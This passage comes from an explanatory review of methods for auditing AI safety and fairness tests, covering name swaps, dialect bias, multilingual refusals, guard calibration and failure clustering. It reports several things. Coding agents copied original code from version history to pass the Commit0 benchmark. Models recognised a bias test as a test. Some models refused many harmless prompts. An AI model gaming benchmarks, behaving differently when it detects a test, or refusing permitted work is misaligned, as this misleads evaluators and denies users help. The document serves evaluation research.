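The second approach, a group-swap test, comes from research on hiring discrimination. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious job applications and found that those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) applies the idea to chatbots by changing the user's name and keeping the rest of the prompt the same, so differences in topic or difficulty cannot explain differences in the responses.

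*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that names signal social class as well as race and gender, that some are more familiar than others, and that no test based on names can fully separate these factors. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) argues that a model's vocabulary may also support some names better than others. Swapping names also misses any bias that depends on how groups write or what they ask about.

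Recent models do well on these tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference after correction for multiple testing. The effect of a candidate's place in the list was about as large as any demographic effect they measured. With extra data, they ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as one previously reported for charitable aid, but their lending and triage data were too imprecise for them to do the same.

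The models also recognised the simplest version of the test, in which four candidates had identical profiles and different names. They ranked the candidates equal every time and, when asked, usually described the request as a check for fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore had to disguise the comparison by giving the candidates profiles of varying quality, balanced across the groups. In a side experiment without this balance, Black candidates appeared to score 0.32 points lower after a change of wording. The two groups had been given different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 on shared applications.

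Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found a similar result in medicine. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain, varying race and sex, and none of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. Pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within one point out of ten. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and in their first study they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They recommend using several names per group, so that the effect of a single name isn't mistaken for a group effect, and measuring how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

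That baseline has to use the same number of scores as the comparison. Even if a model treats everyone alike, the range of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the range of two. Morla and colleagues admit that in an early draft they compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs, and read the ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. With the right baseline, most of the apparent disparity went away. A small effect remained in hiring, where names that suggest white men scored lowest.

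Equal group averages can also conceal arbitrary treatment of individuals. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), changing the name on a résumé had large effects on some applicants' scores even where the gaps between groups disappeared. A tester can catch this by counting how many decisions change when the name changes, then comparing that count with how many change when the same résumé is run again.

A model that shows no bias when tested with names may still show bias when identity is signalled in other ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) signalled race in 14.8 million requests for advice, using names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. For any one type of cue, the Black and White versions changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.98.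 The effects of different cues for the same group correlated at only about 0.66. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues suggested that it favoured Black users and others that it favoured White users. The results for dialect differed most from those for the other cues.

### Dialect

The main earlier finding comes from *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which measured the adjectives language models associated with the writers of tweets. The tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. Most models linked African American English to traits more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The same models produced much more favourable adjectives when a prompt named the writer's race. Larger models were no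 better, and training on human feedback widened the gap between models' explicit statements about race and their responses to dialect.

Later models still show the bias, but its size depends heavily on the test. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, showed ten models the same passage in standard German and in a regional dialect, then asked which writer each adjective in a list suited better. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated". When it had to match the two writers with two jobs, it gave the dialect writer the job needing less education about 95% of the time. Standard German with random errors in half its words produced less bias than dialect on nearly every trait, so odd spelling alone does not explain the bias.

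This side-by-side format probably exaggerates the bias, because a slight but consistent preference for one writer is enough to produce the maximum score. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,019 pairs of tweets. Three models rated tweets in African American English lower when they saw one tweet at a time, and the gap grew when they saw both tweets together.

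*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured small shifts in the probability that ten models gave each adjective after reading a single sentence. All ten linked African American English to more negative words when judging a possible roommate, but the average shift was only modestly larger than that from a trivial change, such as whether the person likes red or blue. Nigerian Pidgin also drew more negative words, while standard Nigerian English drew fewer than standard American English. A slice for "Nigerian users" would mix the two and hide much of the difference.

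These studies give good evidence for the direction of the bias but much weaker evidence for its size. A company that uses a model to rank applicants should test it on rankings, where the effect is likely to be larger. It should also test the model with the dialect named, because Bui and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues both found that this usually made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues had found the opposite for naming race.

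Dialect can affect refusals too, but the evidence is less convincing. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Some prompts included a short biography stating the user's race or nationality, and others had an instruction written in dialect. Qwen3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the biography described the user as Black than when it described them as White, but only 0.6 points more often for African American English than for standard English. Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity triggers safety filters that dialect bypasses.

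Their counts point to another explanation for much of this. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were on policy grounds. In the others, the model failed to complete the sentence, for example by asking for the full prompt. There were 630 such responses with the Black biography and 848 with the White and Singaporean biographies combined, compared with 116 with African American English and 95 with standard English and no biography. So any biography seems to have confused the model, and African American English did no better than a plain request. This does not explain the difference between the Black biography and the other two.

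### The same prompt in 12 languages

Languages differ more than dialects do, and models have far less training text in some than in others. DiagSafe found only slightly worse results in Chinese than in English for most models, but both languages are well represented online. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 South Asian languages that are not well represented online. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion and politics, including 125 harmless ones, and native speakers translated them. Ten models answered every version, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

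For a given model, all 12 translations of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. Even fairly consistent labelling can produce a rate this low. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree about that often. The measure also counts a change from a safe answer to a refusal as a disagreement. The grader was also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A grader that mislabelled one response in ten at random would lower a perfectly consistent model's score to about 28%. On a less strict measure of consistency, the models ranged from 58.0% for Mistral-7B to 84.8% for Grok-3.

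Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, a failure that an English test would miss and a count of unsafe responses would leave out. Across the models, Hindi and Marathi had more safe responses, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. Similar rates across languages can mean that a model performs poorly in all of them. Qwen 1.5's share of safe responses varied less by language than any other model's, but fewer than one in 20 of its responses were safe. Most of these models are now well behind the best, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

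*LSR* (2026) reports a steep drop in refusals in four West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, but about 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala. Each language had only 14 prompts, so the ordering of the four languages is uncertain. *TukaBench* (2026) warns that a low unsafe rate in a less common language may only mean that the model did not understand the question, so testers should read the responses as well as count them.

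### Missing labels and small groups

A company can see the language of a prompt but seldom knows personal attributes such as the user's race, religion or education, and asking would mean storing sensitive information that could leak. Guessing from names or writing style puts some people in the wrong slice. Records can be incomplete even for recruited raters. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, lacks religious affiliation for one group of raters because the vendor did not collect it. Swap tests avoid the privacy problem because the tester invents the users, but they cannot show how real users fare.

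The relevant categories also differ between countries. Caste matters in an Indian evaluation but is often absent from English-language benchmarks. The right label for a response can differ too, so *Pluralis* asks raters to judge safety within each country's legal and social context.

Dividing a test by intersections of groups also leaves few prompts in each. Four races, two sexes and 12 languages make 96 combinations, so a test of 2,000 prompts has about 21 for each. A swap test can run every prompt in every combination, but that requires 192,000 responses. Statistical pooling, covered in the section on test budgets, can help with small groups.

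Many failures are unrelated to identity. In Young and Matthews's study, between 6% and 93% of responses gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose, depending on the model and its settings. At least some of those configurations must be prescribing badly, but an audit that compared only races and sexes could pass them all.

Slices by people can be justified by who bears the harm, even when they explain few of the errors. Suppose 1% of prompts are in a language where the model fails 20% of the time, compared with 4% for all other prompts. That language accounts for less than 5% of all failures, and reducing its failure rate to 4% would lower the overall rate only from 4.16% to 4%. But its speakers face five times the failure rate of other users, and many of them cannot simply switch to another language. In hiring and lending, anti-discrimination law also requires attention to particular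 groups, whatever their share of the errors. A tester who accepts this argument should choose the groups before seeing any results and report all of them, including those with no gap.

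## Slicing by the model's confidence

Someone has to supply the labels for topic and group slices, but a model's output often includes a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The margin is the distance from the answer's score to the decision threshold or to the runner-up's score. Suppose a guard model, a classifier that screens prompts or responses for unsafe content, gives a response a 97% chance of being unsafe. If it blocks anything above 50%, its confidence is 97% and its margin is 47 points.

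A tester has to specify whose confidence defines a slice. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the raw scores a guard model gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe" and rescale them into two probabilities that add up to one. That measures the guard's certainty about a response, which may have little to do with how close the tested model came to refusing. A tester can measure how close the model is to refusing by sending the same prompt many times and recording the share of responses that are refusals. This works even when the developer reveals only the text. Some developers also reveal token probabilities, the chances the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. These are most useful for one-word answers, because in a long answer they reflect both doubt about wording and doubt about whether to comply.

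### Calibration and its error

A classifier is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the outputs:

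ECE = sum over bins of (bin size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a guard labels 1,000 responses as safe or unsafe, and people then check every label:

| Guard's confidence | Responses | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 800 | 97% | 92% | 5 points | 64 |
| 70–90% | 150 | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 33 |
| 50–70% | 50 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 15 |

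The ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 10, or 4.8 points. It depends partly on the choice of bins. With a single bin, the average confidence would be 92.6% and the accuracy 88.8%, giving an ECE of only 3.8 points. The ECE would fall because the guard's underconfidence on the last 50 responses would offset some of its overconfidence elsewhere. A classifier that gave every answer the same confidence would have an ECE of zero if that confidence matched its accuracy, but its scores would be useless for slicing.

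ECE also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, though overconfidence is usually more dangerous. For example, in *TSNBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about industrial computer networks, OpenAI's o3 had the highest ECE of the models tested, at 19.5%, but it rarely expressed high confidence in a wrong answer. For safety work, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) adds a second measure, the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. In the table above, that share is 6.4%.

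### Grading every bin, or only the doubtful cases

The most confident bin in the table has the lowest error rate, but it contains 64 of the 112 errors. A tester who grades all 1,000 responses will find those 64 but won't learn what they have in common. They might all be in one language or all involve one kind of role-play, but the bin shows only that the guard's confidence was high. To find the cause, the tester has to read the errors or divide the bin by another attribute.

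A tester who sends reviewers only the doubtful cases has a worse problem, because reviewers who see only the 200 responses below 90% confidence will find 48 errors and miss the other 64. This arrangement is common. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a system that asks a person to verify a photo's label only when the model is uncertain. A safeguard that takes little work is to review a random sample of the confident cases too. In this example, a sample of 100 would contain eight errors on average, compared with the three that the guard's confidence implies.

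Researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns", and errors made with low confidence "known unknowns". In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost ran an early experiment on these errors with two classifiers that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or adult content. They first took equal numbers of pages from each confidence band, which over-samples pages the classifiers were unsure about, and found errors in 9% of the hate-speech checks and 16% of the adult-content checks. They then paid members of the public to find pages that would fool the classifiers, with larger rewards for more confident mistakes. Errors made up 27% of the pages submitted for the hate-speech classifier and just over 25% of those for the adult-content classifier. In a quarter of these errors, the classifier had called an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence.

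These percentages don't estimate how often the classifiers fail, because people could see a classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page. The more useful finding is that the errors followed patterns, since a new model trained on the submitted pages could tell the offensive ones from the harmless ones fairly well. But the two methods found different failures, so a model trained on the submitted pages did poorly on the errors from the confidence bands, and vice versa.

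Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, used an algorithm to search for confident errors. In one test, they trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, and it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. They discarded every prediction below 65% confidence and divided the rest into groups with similar features and similar confidence. This concentrated the errors in fewer groups than dividing by either confidence or features alone. However, in three of their four datasets they created the blind spot by removing certain kinds of training example, so the errors were bound to share features. Naturally occurring errors may be more scattered.

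### Overconfident guards and graders

Guard models are often miscalibrated. Liu and colleagues tested nine on 12 datasets, and even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr, so a confidence threshold chosen for one model's responses may be wrong for another's.

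Under jailbreak attacks, the guard WildGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9% on prompts, even though its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 92.8%. If both figures come from the same predictions, most of the ECE must come from underconfidence, because an F1 of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most about 13%, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. In that case, reviewing low-confidence cases would catch many of the attacks, but the review queue would be long.

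More recent guards have similar problems. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards, including their own, on seven English benchmarks. Their guard had the lowest average ECE, at 8.8%. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its ECE averaged 13.8%, ranging from 3.2% to 26.9% across benchmarks. Some of that range may come from differences in what the benchmarks count as unsafe, since a guard with a stricter policy than the benchmark will look confidently wrong.

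Lek and colleagues argue that guards react to isolated phrases. As they revealed prompts a little at a time, several guards went from low confidence that the prompt was unsafe to near certainty when a fragment such as "credit card details" appeared. When they paired the same 250 safe responses with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share of responses marked unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. An evaluation that used either guard as its grader would count many safe replies to harmful requests as failures.

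*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as graders are also overconfident. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested models on whether documents were relevant to a search, and every model averaged over 95% confidence on both its right and its wrong yes-or-no verdicts. Slicing by a score like that is almost useless, because if right and wrong verdicts have similar scores, errors make up about the same share of every slice and the lift is close to zero.

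Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match observed accuracy, helps only partly. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted adjustments for 13 graders on one task, such as mathematics, coding or question answering, and applied them to another. One standard adjustment did harm in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, did harm in 9% when fitted to just 16 graded examples from the new task, so a few labels from the tester's own evaluation may help more than many from elsewhere. But temperature scaling stretches or shrinks all the scores without changing their order, so a confident error stays near the top of the ranking, and a review of the least confident fifth covers the same cases as before.

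### How abstaining can widen gaps between groups

In selective prediction, a classifier decides only the cases where its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains on the rest, usually passing them to a person. This normally raises average accuracy on the cases it decides. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed on five datasets that abstaining can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they raised the threshold until the model answered only half the questions. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On a dataset of toxic comments, a higher threshold sometimes helped the worst group and sometimes hurt it.

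Abstaining when confidence is low can reduce a group's accuracy because it removes right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a classifier gets 40 of a group's 100 inputs right and 60 wrong, with low confidence in 20 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. If it abstains on those 40 inputs, it keeps 20 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and its accuracy drops from 40% to 33%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, raising the confidence threshold helps groups whose accuracy starts above 50% and hurts those that start below. When they trained models to do well on the worst group, abstaining helped all groups at more similar rates, but this training requires group labels.

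The same problem can arise across languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Such differences can make a shared confidence threshold unreliable for some languages. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) trained a simple classifier to sort news in 16 languages by topic and set one threshold so that at most 10% of articles would receive a wrong automatic label. The limit held on average but not for Somali, where the classifier labeled about 90% of the articles automatically and got only 79.5% of those right. A similar classifier for sentiment still labeled 9% of tweets in Oromo, a language absent from its training data, and was right on about a third of those, no better than guessing among three options.

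A separate threshold for Somali raised the accuracy of its automatic labels to 94.4%, but people then had to review 43% of the articles instead of 9.5%. Capping every group's error rate therefore doesn't make the service equal. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that under such a cap, groups with high error rates will always receive fewer automatic answers. If human review is slow, Somali speakers will wait longer.

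The gap between groups in how often the classifier answers also depends on the confidence score and the dataset. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested image classifiers on waterbirds and landbirds, some shown against the wrong background. They set thresholds so that one classifier would answer about 80% of the images. When they used the margin as the score, the answer rate for the least-answered group was 13.3 points below average. Using the top class's raw score instead cut this gap to 4.2 points but raised the overall error rate by 2.3 points. On another dataset, the same switch barely changed the gap and raised the worst group's error rate by 5.4 points. Sahoo and colleagues recommend reporting each group's answer rate alongside its error rate, since the error rate can look low only because the classifier abstained on most of the group.

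In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict students' answers abstained on 19–22% of cases for every gender, but on 22–29% for older students and 15–18% for younger ones. A tester who checked only gender would have missed the age gap.

### Calibration within overlapping groups

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated overall and miscalibrated for every group. Suppose a guard model labels 200 responses, half in English and half in Yoruba, and assigns 80% confidence to each label. If it is right on 95% of the English responses and 65% of the Yoruba ones, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, but it is underconfident by 15 points in English and overconfident by 15 points in Yoruba.

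Multicalibration rules this out for a chosen list of groups. At each confidence level *v*, and for each group *g* on the list, the share of correct answers must be close to *v*:

P(correct | confidence = *v*, input in *g*) ≈ *v*

*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) credits Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2018. If the groups don't overlap, a tester can calibrate each one separately. Overlapping groups are harder to handle but more useful, such as when one prompt is in Yoruba, concerns self-harm and uses a role-play format. The standard method is to find a group and confidence level where the gap is too large, correct those scores, and repeat until no large gap remains.

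A tester can use multicalibration to combine confidence with the other axes. For each topic, language and prompt format, the tester compares accuracy with confidence in every confidence bin. If accuracy is only 60% in the 90–100% bin for one language, the tester has found a slice of confident errors that average accuracy for that language and overall calibration might both miss.

The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. In the last section's four-cell example, the unsafe rate was 20% in two combinations of gender and group and zero in the other two. A predictor that was always 90% confident of a safe response would be calibrated for women, men, group A and group B, but off by 10 points in every cell. The tester can add the four cells to the list, but each cell would then need enough graded examples in every confidence bin.

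### Thresholds, borderline cases and unstable refusals

Confidence slices help a developer decide how many responses people should review. In the 1,000-response example, reviewing everything below 70% confidence takes 50 checks and finds 15 errors. Raising the limit to 90% takes another 150 checks and finds 33 more errors. The developer can weigh the extra checks against the harm an error would do. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough to set a usable threshold, provided the examples came from the same kind of traffic the system would handle.

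Low-confidence slices also collect borderline cases, which can show where the grading criteria are unclear. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a text without changing its meaning shifts guards' scores, and a small shift is enough to reverse a verdict near the threshold. When labels are scarce, asking people to label the least certain cases can also help find slices, as the section on automatic search explains.

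Repeated sampling reveals unstable refusals that a single response would miss. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to each of four small open models, 20 times per prompt, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A grader labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of prompts, depending on the model. Some of those changes must be grading errors, since a grader that mislabelled one response in 100 at random would make 18% of stable prompts appear to change. Grading errors are a less likely explanation for the 7–12% of prompts where at least five of the 20 responses differed from the most common label.

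The instability was concentrated in particular topics. By the stricter measure, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models had clearer training on self-harm, whereas it is debatable whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful at all. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the result from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time when the model always chose the most likely word, and 90.3% at the highest temperature.

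Stability is a poor substitute for the share of refusals, though. Larsen's index measures stability as the share of responses with the most common label, so a model that complies with a harmful request 20 times out of 20 gets the same perfect score as one that always refuses. Ranking prompts by their share of refusals separates these two cases. But 20 samples will often miss a rare failure, as five did in the first section's example, and the tester will then group that prompt with the ones that never fail.

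## Slicing by clusters of similar inputs

A confidence ranking can show where a model's errors are without showing what they have in common. Clustering groups inputs whose embeddings lie close together, so nobody has to label them first. The tester then works out what each group contains and computes its failure rate. Clustering can bring together failures that no category on the tester's list describes. But the clusters depend heavily on the tester's choices at each step, especially the embedding.

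### The procedure, and what can go wrong

Testers first choose what to embed. Prompts are the obvious choice, but responses are useful too. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 paper on how chatbots respond to people in crisis, clustered its scenarios to find themes and its harmful responses to find types of failure. Because refusals tend to resemble one another, clustering all the responses may only separate refusals from answers, without showing which prompts cause trouble. Clustering only the harmful responses gives no failure rate, because 40 failures on one theme could come from 50 prompts or from 5,000. Testers can also embed whole transcripts, a model's internal activations, or a record of which models failed on each input.

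Embeddings often contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and testers usually compress them before clustering. They often use UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep each input's nearest neighbours close to it. UMAP is partly random, and *ibUMAP* (2026) warns that clusters can change between runs even when the overall layout looks similar.

Two common clustering algorithms are k-means and HDBSCAN. With k-means, the tester chooses the number of clusters. The algorithm places that many centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its inputs. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every input ends up in a cluster, however poorly it fits. HDBSCAN forms clusters from dense regions and leaves the inputs between them unclustered. It can leave out a large share of the data, or put much of it into one cluster.

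Unclustered inputs need their own row in the results. Suppose HDBSCAN leaves 800 of 2,000 prompts unclustered, and the model fails on 64 of those and on 36 of the other 1,200. A table that listed only the clusters would show a failure rate of 3%, when the rate across all the prompts is 5%, and would omit nearly two-thirds of the failures.

Testers often choose between settings using the silhouette score. If *a* is an input's average distance from the rest of its cluster, and *b* is its average distance from the inputs in the nearest other cluster, its score is:

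silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

The average over all inputs is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. A high average doesn't mean the clusters separate failures from successes, because the formula doesn't take into account which inputs led to failures.

The random seed and the settings can change the clusters considerably. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) clustered 618 verified errors in AI-written medical notes. Three seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters. Agreement between these groupings, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was between 0.67 and 0.81, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. Different settings gave 17 to 54 clusters and left 33 to 119 errors unclustered. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports agreement of about 0.72 between runs of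 standard methods. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026) took the sensible precaution of rerunning its ten best settings with six seeds each and choosing one that scored well on average and varied little.

Testers often name a cluster by showing a language model the few inputs nearest its centre. These are the most typical members, so the name may not fit the others. Adding some random members, as the same study did, makes the sample more representative. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested their cluster names by giving a language model only the descriptions and asking it to assign each text to a cluster. The model correctly assigned 98.1% of the texts in a cluster about counting objects, but only 41.7% of those in a cluster about time, distance and speed, so a failure rate reported under the second name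 would be misleading.

### Why clusters often reproduce the topic list

Clusters can separate a failure from other inputs only if the embedding represents whatever sets the failure apart. Many embeddings mainly represent subject matter. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, embedded prompts from five safety benchmarks and found six clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.47. The clusters matched familiar harm categories, including hate, self-harm, privacy and illegal weapons. The labeling method made a match more likely, because GPT-4 labeled each cluster from an existing taxonomy, based on four of its prompts. It could answer "other" but never did.

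The benchmarks also differed in prompt length. The median was between 55 and 136 characters in three of them and over 700 in the other two, one of which concentrated on privacy and the other on self-harm. If a model failed mainly on long prompts, the privacy and self-harm clusters would have high failure rates, and the tester might attribute the failures to the topics.

Harmful responses can cluster by topic too. In *HarmProfile* (2026), those about hate, privacy and sexual content formed tight groups, while those about fraud were more scattered. Such clusters, like a table of results by topic, would probably not have revealed DiagSafe's main finding, that unsafe rates jumped when a harmful request was part of an ordinary task.

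Instructing an embedding model to represent a particular property may not produce clusters based on that property. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 answers to school maths problems after instructing one embedding model to represent the style of reasoning, but the answers were still grouped by subject, such as money or time. They had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which a person can name. They ran the answers through Llama 3.3 70B, kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", and clustered on those alone. One cluster held answers that used words like "first" and "then", and another held answers that linked their steps with "so" and "since".

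The model that reads the text can be different from the one being tested, so this method also works when a developer keeps the tested model's activations private. However, before the company Goodfire released this autoencoder, it removed many of the features for harmful content, the ones a safety tester is most likely to want.

Rewriting the text before embedding it can also reduce the influence of topic. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) searched for misbehaviour in transcripts of coding agents. Because raw actions can cluster by software project, the researchers had a language model summarise each action's purpose in general terms, such as "search for relevant function definition". They then mapped the summaries in two dimensions and looked for regions where one group's actions were unusually common.

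On a coding benchmark called Commit0, this revealed that agents were copying the original code from the project's version history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The benchmark had counted the copied code as correct, so a search limited to recorded failures would have missed the problem.

In another test, 2% of an agent's actions involved looking through the version history. In the review order that Hodoscope suggested, the first example of cheating came third on average. It came 31st without the summaries and 29th in a random order. An order based on HDBSCAN clusters did worse than random, at 87th, although that position varied widely between runs. Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group, because if every agent cheated equally often, no region would stand out.

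### Clustering by which models fail

A tester with results from several models can group inputs by which models failed on them. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compared this method with clustering by meaning. Saban works at Patronus AI, which sells AI evaluation tools. The paper analysed 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed, covering maths, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. None of the benchmarks was about safety, but a tester could apply the same method to unsafe responses.

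Each task has a text embedding and a pass record, a row of numbers showing whether each of 18 models passed. The method scales both to the same length, multiplies the text embedding by a weight α and the pass record by 1 − α, and joins them. It then compresses the result with UMAP and clusters it with HDBSCAN.

With text alone (α = 1), HDBSCAN left 45.2% of the tasks unclustered, and 40% of the clusters contained tasks from more than one benchmark. With α = 0.1, where the pass record dominates, it left 3.0% unclustered, and 86.7% of the clusters contained tasks from more than one benchmark. Saban concludes that knowing which models fail on a task is more useful for organising failures than knowing the task's text.

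The clusters are less distinct than these figures suggest, with a silhouette score of only 0.119. Saban reports choosing α by silhouette score, but α = 0.3 scored higher, at 0.28, though it left 23.7% of the tasks unclustered. The 86.7% figure is also inconsistent with 25 clusters, because no whole number out of 25 gives that percentage. It matches 13 out of 15, and the paper mentions an earlier version with 15 clusters.

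To show that the clusters were real, Saban shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times, and the silhouette score never came close to the original. But the test kept the original cluster assignments, which HDBSCAN had fitted to the unshuffled data, so the shuffled data was bound to score worse. Reclustering after each shuffle would have been a fairer test. The pass records were also missing more than half of their entries, because 12 of the models had results for only three of the six benchmarks. Filling each gap with the model's average gave the 25 clusters, while four other ways of handling the gaps gave between 10 and 14.

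Many of the recorded failures may be scoring errors. On 91% of the general-knowledge questions and 98% of the tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, at least one of the four recent models failed. On most of these, all four failed. In one cluster of business questions, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the time and the older Llama 3 70B only 7%. A fault in reading the newer models' answers could produce this pattern. It could also explain why knowledge questions and coding problems ended up in the same clusters, since the same models would appear to fail on both.

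In a separate study of attacks on AI agents, Saban found a clearer grading fault. A language model graded one type of attack as successful in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, but the logs showed that the agents had only described the malicious script and had not sent any data. Saban could see this because the records included both the grader's verdict and the network activity.

### Finding a new model's weaknesses with 50 tasks

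Saban also tested whether the clusters could reveal a model's weaknesses from a small sample of tasks. For each of the 18 models, the method built clusters from the other 17, tested the held-out model on a sample, and ranked the clusters by how often that model failed. Kendall's tau compares this ranking with the one from all the tasks. It is the share of cluster pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 is what guessing would achieve.

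| Sampling method | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cluster | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| By benchmark | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| By uncertainty | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

With 50 tasks, sampling by cluster put about 90% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 82% for sampling by benchmark and 67% for random sampling. Sampling by benchmark matched sampling by cluster by 100 tasks, and sampling by uncertainty recovered the whole ranking with 500.

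This comparison favours sampling by cluster, because the same clusters define the weaknesses, and a method that draws tasks from each cluster has an advantage at ranking those clusters. Holding out the model keeps its results from shaping the clusters but doesn't remove this circularity. A fairer test would use weaknesses defined by somebody else. The procedure is also supposed to take at least three tasks from every cluster. With 25 clusters, that requires at least 75 tasks, so it is unclear how the procedure worked with only 50.

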